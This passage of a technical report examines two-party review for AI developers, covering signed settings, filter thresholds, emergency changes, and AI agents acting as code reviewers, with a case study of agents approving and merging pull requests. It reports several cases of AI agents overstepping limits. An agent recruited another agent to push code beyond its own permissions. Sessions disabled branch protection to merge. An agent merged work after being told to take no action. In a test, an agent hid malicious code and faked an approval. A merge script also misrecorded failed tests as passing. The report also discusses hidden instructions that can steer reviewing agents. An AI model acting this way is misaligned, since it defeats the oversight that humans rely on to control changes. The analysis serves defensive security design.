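7. **Compare live settings with approved ones.** Each server reports the hash of the bundle it is using, and a separate program alerts the security team to any hash that nobody approved.

This design extends Google's rule on submitted configurations to settings that a program reads while it runs.

The second step addresses the July incident, provided that no other code adds instructions afterwards. Some text, such as the date or the user's saved preferences, has to be added later, but the reviewer can approve a template and the rule for filling it in. The server can also log a hash of the fixed part of each prompt that reaches the model, which would expose a stray instruction. Customers who build their own products on the model may write prompts and choose sampling settings, so the bundle should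 set limits on those choices.

The signing service needs the same protection as the build system. The key that servers use to check signatures should be part of the reviewed program, because an engineer who could replace it in a settings file could make servers accept bundles they had signed themselves. The comparison in the last step is still useful when every server checks signatures, because an administrator with shell access might change a value in a running program. That administrator might also be able to falsify the server's report.

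Suppose 30 people at the company with 200 engineers, including product managers and on-call staff, can edit settings on an internal web page. If 12 of them are among the 34 people and tokens already counted, the other 18 are new, and 34 + 18 = 52 identities can change the running service without anyone else's approval. The design removes those 18, as long as the company also revokes their direct write access to the settings database or the servers ignore what they write there.

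### One threshold, changed by one person

The company's safety filter scores each request from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to seek help with a cyberattack, and blocks any that score 0.80 or more. Of 10 million requests a day, 5,000 reach that score, and 1,500 of those reach 0.95.

Security researchers complain that the filter blocks legitimate questions, so at 6 p.m. on a Friday, Ana raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 on the settings page. She means well, as the xAI employee did in February. The filter now lets through 3,500 more requests a day. A colleague notices at 6 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later. By then the filter has let through 8,750 additional requests, including 1,750 harmful ones if a fifth of them are harmful.

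Nobody noticed sooner because a loose filter causes no errors, and fewer users complain about refusals. Automatic monitoring would catch the change only if it tracked the number of blocked requests, which fell by 70%.

Under the reviewed design, Ana can still type 0.95 into the database, but the servers ignore it because it isn't in a signed bundle, so she has to open a pull request. Ben can't judge the change from the number alone, so a test job applies the old and new thresholds to a stored sample of the previous day's traffic. It estimates that 3,500 more requests would pass each day and shows Ben 50 of them, with personal details removed. About ten of the 50 are likely to be harmful. Ben rejects the change and suggests a separate, reviewed exemption for researchers whose identity the company has verified.

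If Ben had approved the change carelessly, the staged release would have given the company another chance to catch the mistake. With 1% of traffic, the new threshold would let through only about 35 additional requests a day. Blocked requests in that group would fall from about 50 to 15, a large enough drop for an automatic rule to stop the release.

### Changes that can't wait

Requiring approval can also prolong harm. If attackers discover on a Sunday night a wording that gets past the filter, the on-call engineer needs to respond within minutes. The company can prepare by having two people agree in advance on a few changes in a safe direction that one person may make alone.

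| Setting | What one person may do | What needs two people |
|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold | Lower it from 0.80, but not below 0.60 | Raise it above the approved value |
| Tool permissions | Turn a tool off | Turn a tool on |
| Routing | Switch to another model already approved for the same users | Add a model |
| System prompt | Restore a version from a short approved list | Use any new wording |
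| Logging and monitoring | Nothing | Make any change |

The signing service can enforce these limits by issuing an emergency signature only if the new value is within them. It alerts the security team immediately, and a second person reviews the change within a day. Auditors accept similar later reviews for emergency fixes. The tighter setting should stay in place until that review, because an automatic expiry could loosen the filter during an attack. The engineer can undo a mistake by returning to the current approved value.

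Without the lower limit of 0.60, one angry employee could shut down the service by setting the threshold to zero, which would block every request. The approved list of older prompts also has to be short. If two people tighten a prompt after an incident, they should remove the previous version from the list, or one person could restore it.

No kind of addition to a prompt is reliably safe. An xAI employee added an instruction restricting which sources Grok could use, and Anthropic added one that only asked for shorter answers. Each change could have looked cautious to the person who made it.

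Even turning something off can cause an outage. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers disabled an internal testing tool that they believed had no effect on customers. The change went out through the instant route and for 25 minutes affected about 28% of the web traffic the company handled. The engineers had used the same off switch several times before, but never on that type of rule (Cloudflare, 2025). A company should therefore test each emergency change in advance, including at its limits, and try it on a small share of traffic first if the situation allows even a minute's delay.

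Some emergencies require a change in the other direction. If a faulty update makes the filter block ordinary questions about cooking, someone may have to raise the threshold above the approved value. That should take two people, so a second person has to be on call. Getting the second approval probably takes little time compared with finding the cause. In its December outage, Cloudflare reversed the change 21 minutes after declaring an incident, and a colleague on the same call could have approved a one-line reversal in a minute or two.

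The approval system must also keep working during an outage. Cloudflare found that its security tools had kept staff from the systems they needed to repair, and that only a handful of people had emergency access. It has since created backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill in April 2026. Wider access speeds up repairs, but unless the backup route requires two people, it also increases the number who can act alone. An AI developer could let many employees approve emergency changes, and practice with them regularly, without letting any of them approve their own.

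## When an AI agent may count as the second reviewer, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent can approve a change within minutes at any hour, even when no colleague is available. In 2026, GitHub and Anthropic released agents whose approval can satisfy a branch rule. The value of that approval depends on who wrote the change and which threat the rule is meant to stop.

### Who writes and who approves

Suppose Ana wants to change the weight-loading service. The table shows which threats a required approval still covers, depending on whether a person or an agent writes the change and whether a person or an agent approves it.

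| Author and approver | Honest mistake in the code | Ana is dishonest, or a thief has her account | Someone manipulates the agent that writes the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes, an agent approves | Covered fairly well | Covered only if the agent recognizes the harm | Doesn't arise |
| An agent writes for Ana, and she approves | Covered if she reads the code | Not covered | Covered if she reads the code |
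| An agent writes for Ana, and another agent approves | Partly covered, since both may miss the same fault | Covered only if one of the agents refuses | Partly covered, since the same text may mislead both |
| An agent writes for Ana, and Ben approves | Covered if Ben reads the code | Covered if Ben recognizes the harm | Covered if Ben reads the code |

An agent that reviews Ana's own code offers some protection against a thief, but less than Ben does, because the thief can run a similar model privately and rewrite the backdoor until that model accepts it. Ben would probably become suspicious after the first attempt.

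Ana's approval of code she asked an agent to write isn't two-party review, even though the record shows two names, because she could have dictated the change line by line. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Counting the developer is reasonable when the review is meant to catch mistakes, but not when it is meant to guard against insider threats.

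### What GitHub counts

If Ana asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to create a pull request, GitHub lets her approve it but doesn't count her approval toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it. This is still weaker than SLSA's highest source level, which requires two trusted people to approve an agent's change. On GitHub, one other person's approval can be enough even if Ana never read what Copilot wrote.

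GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of August 27, announced that full automatic reviews now cover pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to its organizations, which can leave it to individual repositories. Repository administrators can limit it to certain file paths.

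Neither notice rules out Copilot approving a change it wrote. If GitHub allows this, Ana's approval of the change she requested wouldn't count but Copilot's would, and she could merge the change without another person seeing it. A company should test this case before turning approvals on.

It should also test what happens after a new push. GitHub says it dismisses Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's", but a person's approval remains valid after later pushes unless an administrator has set new pushes to dismiss it.

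GitHub has since changed how people request and manage these reviews. Scripts can request them through an API, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of October 2. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), the notice of November 6, lists no change to how approvals count, but three of its changes matter here:

- The API now labels Copilot's reviews explicitly, so an audit script can separate them from people's.
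- Administrators can exempt accounts from the rule that automatically requests a Copilot review.
- A token with permission to administer a repository can change whether Copilot follows the repository's custom instructions when it reviews.

The last of these adds to the identities a company has to count, because whoever controls a reviewer's instructions can influence its verdict.

In 2021, GitHub treated a bot's approval as a security problem, since an engineer could write both a change and the workflow that approved it. Copilot's approval is safer only if the change's author can't control Copilot.

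### Anthropic's approval policy file

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a set of three agents that take a pull request from review to approval. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, calls the approving agent, Claude Approvals, the most delicate of the three. This agent is in public beta and follows a policy file in the repository. For each set of files, the policy specifies how many people must approve and whether Claude may approve as well. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies.

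According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a rule that requires one person lets authors merge changes that nobody else has looked at, because the author can count as that person. A rule that requires no people can let a bot's change merge unseen. Claude's approval can also satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval, even if Claude hasn't reviewed the change, because a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review by itself. Administrators can make approval depend on a passing review, and can require a person other than the author.

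Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so Ana can't loosen it in the same pull request as her change. She could loosen it in an earlier pull request if the policy let Claude approve edits to the policy file. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn the feature on, unless an owner has turned it off for the whole organization.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, accepts that an AI agent may count as the second reviewer but objects that the permissive starter policy does not protect the files that steer agents. A company should require human approval for changes to those files, the policy, the list of code owners, workflows and anything the pipeline runs. Test scripts also need human approval because a pipeline may run them with credentials, even though they look like a safe place to start.

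A policy can also use a classifier, such as a model that judges how risky a change is. Mawer argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. This is good advice because the company's normal rule still applies if an attacker fools the classifier.

### Whether an agent can be SLSA's trusted robot

Under SLSA, only humans count as trusted persons, so an AI agent could count as the second reviewer only through the exception for trusted robots, whose "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced".

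Under a literal reading of the two-party review requirement, an approving agent might qualify as the second reviewer. The company could keep the agent's token away from employees and require two people for any change to its program, standing instructions or model, so that nobody could alter the agent alone.

But Ana can still influence the agent's decision. Dependabot follows fixed rules, but a comment in Ana's change could persuade a language model to approve it, without anyone touching the agent's identity or codebase. SLSA's definition doesn't mention input, probably because it was written for simpler robots. The exception is meant to exclude robots that one person can steer, so an agent that reads untrusted text doesn't fit its purpose.

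SLSA also limits trusted robots to "explicitly defined contexts". An agent that updates version numbers in one file could meet this requirement, particularly if an ordinary program checks that it changed nothing else, but an agent that reviews arbitrary changes to the weight-loading service could hardly meet it.

### How Anthropic's own practice moved

In March 2026, Anthropic released the review agents it ran on nearly every pull request. It said they wouldn't approve changes and that approval was "still a human call". According to Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as wrong. This low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many faults the agents missed.

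By July, the team behind Claude Code no longer had a person review every change. Cat Wu explained in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that code owners still reviewed critical changes by hand, while Claude alone reviewed many changes to the product's outer layers. The team had taken more than six months to reach this point. It removed human review from groups of files once the agents seemed to catch every issue there, though it could only judge this by the issues that somebody eventually noticed. It also turned changes that had caused incidents into tests for the AI reviewer.

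By August, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, had described a company-wide review system in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton reported that Claude wrote about 80% of merged code. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. It logs every automated approval and the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes. A new reviewing agent starts in "shadow mode", in which it can only comment, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

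Like an auditor's sample, this one can miss a malicious change. Suppose the company with 200 engineers let agents approve 6,000 changes a year, of which a classifier rated 1,000 as risky. If people reread 200 of the risky changes and 100 of the other 5,000, they have a 20% chance of rereading a malicious change that was rated risky, but only a 2% chance if it was rated routine. A competent attacker would try to make the change look routine. People also reread changes only after approval, when the code may already be running.

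Anthropic automates approval because of the volume of changes. It reported in October that it had merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The May figure is an average, but the September figure may be closer to a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even at 17,000 a day, a five-minute human review of each change would take about 1,400 hours, or the full working day of about 177 people.

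By mid-July Anthropic had moved nearly all changes in its main repository from GitHub's approval rules to its own review system, Antique. Anthropic's protection against insiders therefore depends partly on who can administer Antique.

Claude Code has a separate repository, where a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Changes to some files always need a person's approval, and unresolved findings from the reviewing agents block a merge. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

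The revert rate is decent evidence that the new process handles mistakes at least as well as the old one, although better coding models may explain part of the result. It provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because an undiscovered backdoor doesn't get reverted and a single theft of model weights would barely change the rate. If the author can be the only human involved in a change, the process isn't two-party review, and every engineer who can merge such a change belongs in the count of identities that can act alone.

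This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a settings menu. Clinton says entire codebases strictly require human approval but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they include every service that can read weights.

### An agent that asked another agent

Clinton also describes an incident that an approval rule stopped. An Anthropic agent that investigates production failures can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to push a fix. The second agent could write code, but a human review gate caught the change.

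The incident-response agent had narrow permissions, as good practice recommends. The flaw was assuming that an agent can do only what its own permissions allow, when it could also ask an agent with different permissions for help. Clinton concludes that companies should draw the boundary around access and actions, including an agent's access to other agents.

The requirement for human approval mattered because the agents' separate roles had not kept them independent of each other. If a third agent had been able to approve the fix, a change that no person requested could have reached production without any person reading it. A company can reduce this risk by recording which person or agent started each request and passing that record along with the request. The code host could then refuse automated approval for any request started by an agent.

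### The case against human inspection

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. His argument has three parts:

- Agents can serve every stated goal of review at lower cost. He takes four goals from a study of Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes.
- Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. The code looks plausible, careful reading takes too long, and people approve without really checking. The faster agents write, the longer the queue grows.
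- Human review costs more than it is worth for routine changes. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

Monperrus is persuasive about careless approvals and about the queue, where Anthropic's merge figures support him. He presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence on automated review is several years old, so that evidence probably understates what agents can now do. More importantly, his list of goals leaves out preventing one person from acting alone. An agent could find more bugs than Ben and still be a poor substitute for him in two-party review. Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes and regulated code, so he and a cautious AI developer might agree about the weight-loading service.

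He acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, perhaps using different models. Clinton argues that agents with narrow, separate tasks don't share blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's published process is Claude. In the blogger's own logs, 29 of 51 reviews by other companies' models found a serious bug in changes that Claude had already reviewed.

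These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs were in only about 10 changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs may have entered after Claude's review. The logs also don't compare these results with a second Claude review, which might have found some of the same bugs. But in paddo's separate tests, some models repeated the same mistake in all four runs, which supports the objection. Using a second company's model is cheap and probably worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the threat from Ana, who can test her change against both models.

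Manipulated input is a harder problem. Monperrus concedes that hidden instructions in a pull request could make an agent approve it, and that no defense fully solves this. Human reviewers can be deceived too, as the maintainers who accepted Jia Tan's changes were, but an attacker could first test the deception on an exact copy of the agent, which isn't possible with a person.

The agent that writes a code change may also be the attacker. ai.rud.is described a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent hid malicious code in a bug fix and faked approval from a second account. A reviewer built on the same model may be a poor safeguard against such an agent.

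The remaining objection is accountability. Monperrus accepts that legal and organizational rules assume a named human decision-maker, and that an automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm. He would escalate uncertain or high-risk changes to people. A company could instead hold the engineer who submits a change responsible for whatever merges, which gives honest engineers a reason to check their agents' work. But this would not deter an engineer who plans to steal weights and has already accepted that responsibility, or a thief who avoids it by using the engineer's account.

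For the weight-loading service, the company can let agents block a change but not approve it. Ana's pull request would then need a clean review from two different models as well as Ben's approval. If she fools both models, she still needs Ben's approval. If someone manipulates a model into objecting to good code, the change is delayed, but two people can overrule the model.

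## What approval records show when agents use people's accounts, 2026

A rule that lets agents block a change but not approve it works only if the code host can distinguish an agent's approval from a person's. GitHub records which account approved a change. It labels Copilot's reviews as Copilot's, but many coding agents run on an engineer's computer under the engineer's login, so GitHub records their actions as the engineer's.

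Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team, measured how often this happened in its own repository. The company builds software that analyzes confidential documents for credit funds. It was preparing to show a SOC 2 auditor that someone other than the author approves every change. Manji, the technical lead, examined all 786 pull requests merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions.

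Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once through a single GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed and approved colleagues' pull requests, and another ran the merges. The two other engineers also used agents through their own accounts, so no agent had a separate account.

Of the 786 pull requests, 229 have an explicit marker of agent involvement, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Manji's account opened another 428 without one. The transcripts cover 342 of those and show that agent sessions opened 330 of them. Agents therefore probably took part in about 84% of the pull requests. The share may be higher, because the engineers didn't always mark their agents' work.

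### A test for each merge

Manji checked every merge in three steps:

1. Find the last revision in the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that exact revision, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and it doesn't count if GitHub or a person dismissed it.
3. Find the latest run of the required tests on that revision that started before the merge. It must have passed and finished before the merge.

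A merge needs both an approval and passing tests. The second step fails if the approval is stale, and the third fails if the tests don't pass until five minutes after the merge.

GitHub should guarantee both conditions on a protected branch. The test doesn't rely on GitHub's settings, so it can still find merges made while someone had switched the rule off. The table leaves out routine updates by a dependency bot.

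| Period and destination | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Passing tests on it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 27, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| September 28 to October 2, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| From October 3, main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| From October 3, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could merge without approval, and most merges had none. From October 3, the team left enforcement on, and all 263 merges into main passed the test. An audit script that checked only for a non-author approval and passing tests would have found no violations from that date on.

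### 71 approvals with an unknown decider

For 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried an agent marker, so one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval. GitHub showed these merges as one engineer's work approved by a colleague.

From September 28 on, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and an agent session submitted every approval. Manji matched each approval to a command in the transcripts, then checked a random sample of 15 by hand and found all 15 correct.

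Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and had a session pass them on, but left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so the number of changes merged without a human decision could be anywhere from 0 to 71 and can no longer be determined.

The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but agents may have helped review them. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post, but could miss whatever the agents missed. Manji couldn't check how often this happened because transcripts from the engineers' computers weren't available.

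An approving session is a serious weakness against insider threats, even if it usually reviews well. Suppose one of the 200 engineers in the earlier example lets a session approve colleagues' changes without asking. Any of the other 199 could then merge a change that no second person has read, as long as the session accepts it. The branch rule would still require a second account, but the number of engineers who could merge a change without another person's review would be almost back to the original 200.

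### Merges that the rule didn't stop

The account that agents used for approvals could also turn off the approval rule. On September 25, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and sessions merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From September 30, during urgent security work, scripts removed enforcement before individual merges and restored it afterwards.

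The team had recorded this last group as an emergency change, so the agents weren't necessarily acting against anyone's wishes. But of the 17 merges into main or production that broke the rule between September 28 and October 2, four never got approval, and the other 13 got it only after the merge. Every branch protection change that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

On October 1, with enforcement off, the merge script recorded four pull requests as having passed their tests when they hadn't. It had read a combined status instead of the result of the required test. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

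The fastest merges happened on October 14. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight. A session then merged the upper seven from the top down, each into the one below, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged with an outdated approval and before tests on the new revision had started. The tests began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

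GitHub allowed this because the company protected only main and production. When the combined change of 1,325 lines was proposed for main, GitHub dismissed the old approval, and the engineer approved the new revision before the merge. The stack therefore broke no company rule and put nothing unapproved into main. It would have been much more serious if the company had also deployed from working branches.

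Written instructions were a poor substitute for enforcement. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections written for the agents, and technical controls fully enforced only three of them.

GitHub also doesn't enforce conditions written in an approval. Just after the study period, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead.

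### How far the case generalizes

The study covers one new repository and three people, and enforcement stayed on for only the last two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and outsiders can't check the private transcripts. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show what to expect at other companies.

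The main finding doesn't depend on that percentage. GitHub records an approval the same way whether a person or a program uses the account. Manji also had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in the company's own controls.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a research project in which AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof in quantum complexity theory. Agents generated all the code, yet 2,314 of the 2,778 commits (83%) are under human accounts, and only 788 commits name an agent anywhere. The early sessions used the Git credentials already on the researchers' computers.

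### What public repositories show

Larger studies of public projects depend on the same kind of record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by agents.

That figure says little about whether people treat agents' code differently, so Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's main table. (Its text says that people and agents both took part in 40.34% of the reviewed agent pull requests, but the counts give 31.09%.)

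| Recorded reviewers | All agent pull requests (33,596) | Agent pull requests in shared projects (9,616) | Human pull requests in the same projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones, so the 84% probably reflects which projects are in the sample more than neglect of agents' code. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on human pull requests.

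A maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, but Duma and colleagues counted even an approval without a comment as no review. They may also have counted an agent's comment as human review if it was posted from a person's account. The study can show how much visible discussion took place, but not how many changes a second person examined.

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, looked at who merged agents' work. Of 29,585 completed pull requests, mostly from 2025, automated accounts merged only 54. A person had reviewed 33 of these first. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person might have set them to merge automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan concluded that logs show who carried out a merge but not who decided on it.

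The researchers treat those 21 merges as an upper limit on how often agents had authority of their own. That limit holds only if people controlled the accounts classed as human, which the researchers identified by account type and name. At Bashi AI, sessions directly issued at least 262 of the 317 merges that Manji's account made from September 28 on, and this method would have classed them all as human. The finding that people kept nearly all merge authority therefore shows only which accounts held it.

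Commits are no better as evidence. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that GitHub's web account was the recorded committer for 4,693 of 5,291 commits, because GitHub uses it for merges made through the website. No commit listed an agent as committer. *AgenTag* (2026) tries to recognize agents from traces in their pull requests. Such a tool may show that an agent prepared a change, but not whether a person decided to accept it.

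### Agents that review agents

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 2.83 million public pull requests written by agents and identified an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%) of them. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review.

In Duma and colleagues' sample, the share with an AI review was about 35%. The two figures are compatible, since popular projects are probably more likely to install review tools, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted only agents that left a recognizable signature. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't collect human reviews, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often agents replaced people. Two products may use the same underlying model, so a review by a different product isn't necessarily independent.

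Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 127 of 281 pull requests reviewed only by agents (45%) and 804 of 1,176 reviewed only by people (68%). This is weak evidence that agents review badly, because a maintainer with no interest in a change may never comment on it. The change would then have only an agent's review, and the maintainer's lack of interest would also make a merge less likely.

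Whether a change was merged is a poor measure of its quality. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Only 18 delivered what the researchers required, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. The engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews helped when they tested a change against real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the diff. One of them found a new test that had passed in the pipeline but failed in three of five local runs.

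### Separate identities for agents

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 29.3% would pause a review of AI-written code because its ownership was unclear, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. At Bashi AI, the two engineers rated their ability to tell whether an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request at only 2 and 3 out of 5.

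Products differ in how they identify their agents. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the work as co-author. Claude Code replies to reviewers under the person's account, with a label in the text, and users can turn off the line that names it in commits. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent, but the documented fields for a submitted review don't include whether it was an approval or what the reviewer checked.

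Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, along with several other changes. Most were still untested when the study ended.

| Remedy | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|
| Give each kind of agent its own identity, and require approval from a code owner who is a person | Untested |
| Let only people change branch protection | Untested |
| Require someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push | Untested |
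| Name the agent session in every review and merge | Untested |
| Decide which branches the rules cover, including working branches if their merges must count as evidence | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required test on the exact revision | In use after the October 1 error |
| Run the merge test on a schedule | Run once, for the study |
| Log every change to branch protection, with who made it and why | Untested |
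| Ask reviewers regularly what they read | Asked once, for the study |

Three days after the study period, agents at Bashi AI were still using Manji's account. The company planned to separate the identities before its audit.

Giving agents a separate account isn't enough, because on GitHub the permission to open a pull request also allows an agent to submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests a code-owners file that lists only people. Agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the review requirement. Agents also must not be able to use the person's own login. If Ben's agents run on the computer where he is logged in to GitHub, one of them may be able to approve as Ben. For the weight-loading service, he should approve from a device or browser profile that no agent can use.

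Giving agents separate identities can also let the person who requested a change approve it. If Ana's agent opens a pull request under its own identity, GitHub will probably count Ana's approval as a second person's, even though she requested the change. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval for Copilot's pull requests, but a company can't assume that it does the same for other agents. The company should therefore follow SLSA's rule of two human approvals for an agent's changes to the weight-loading service.
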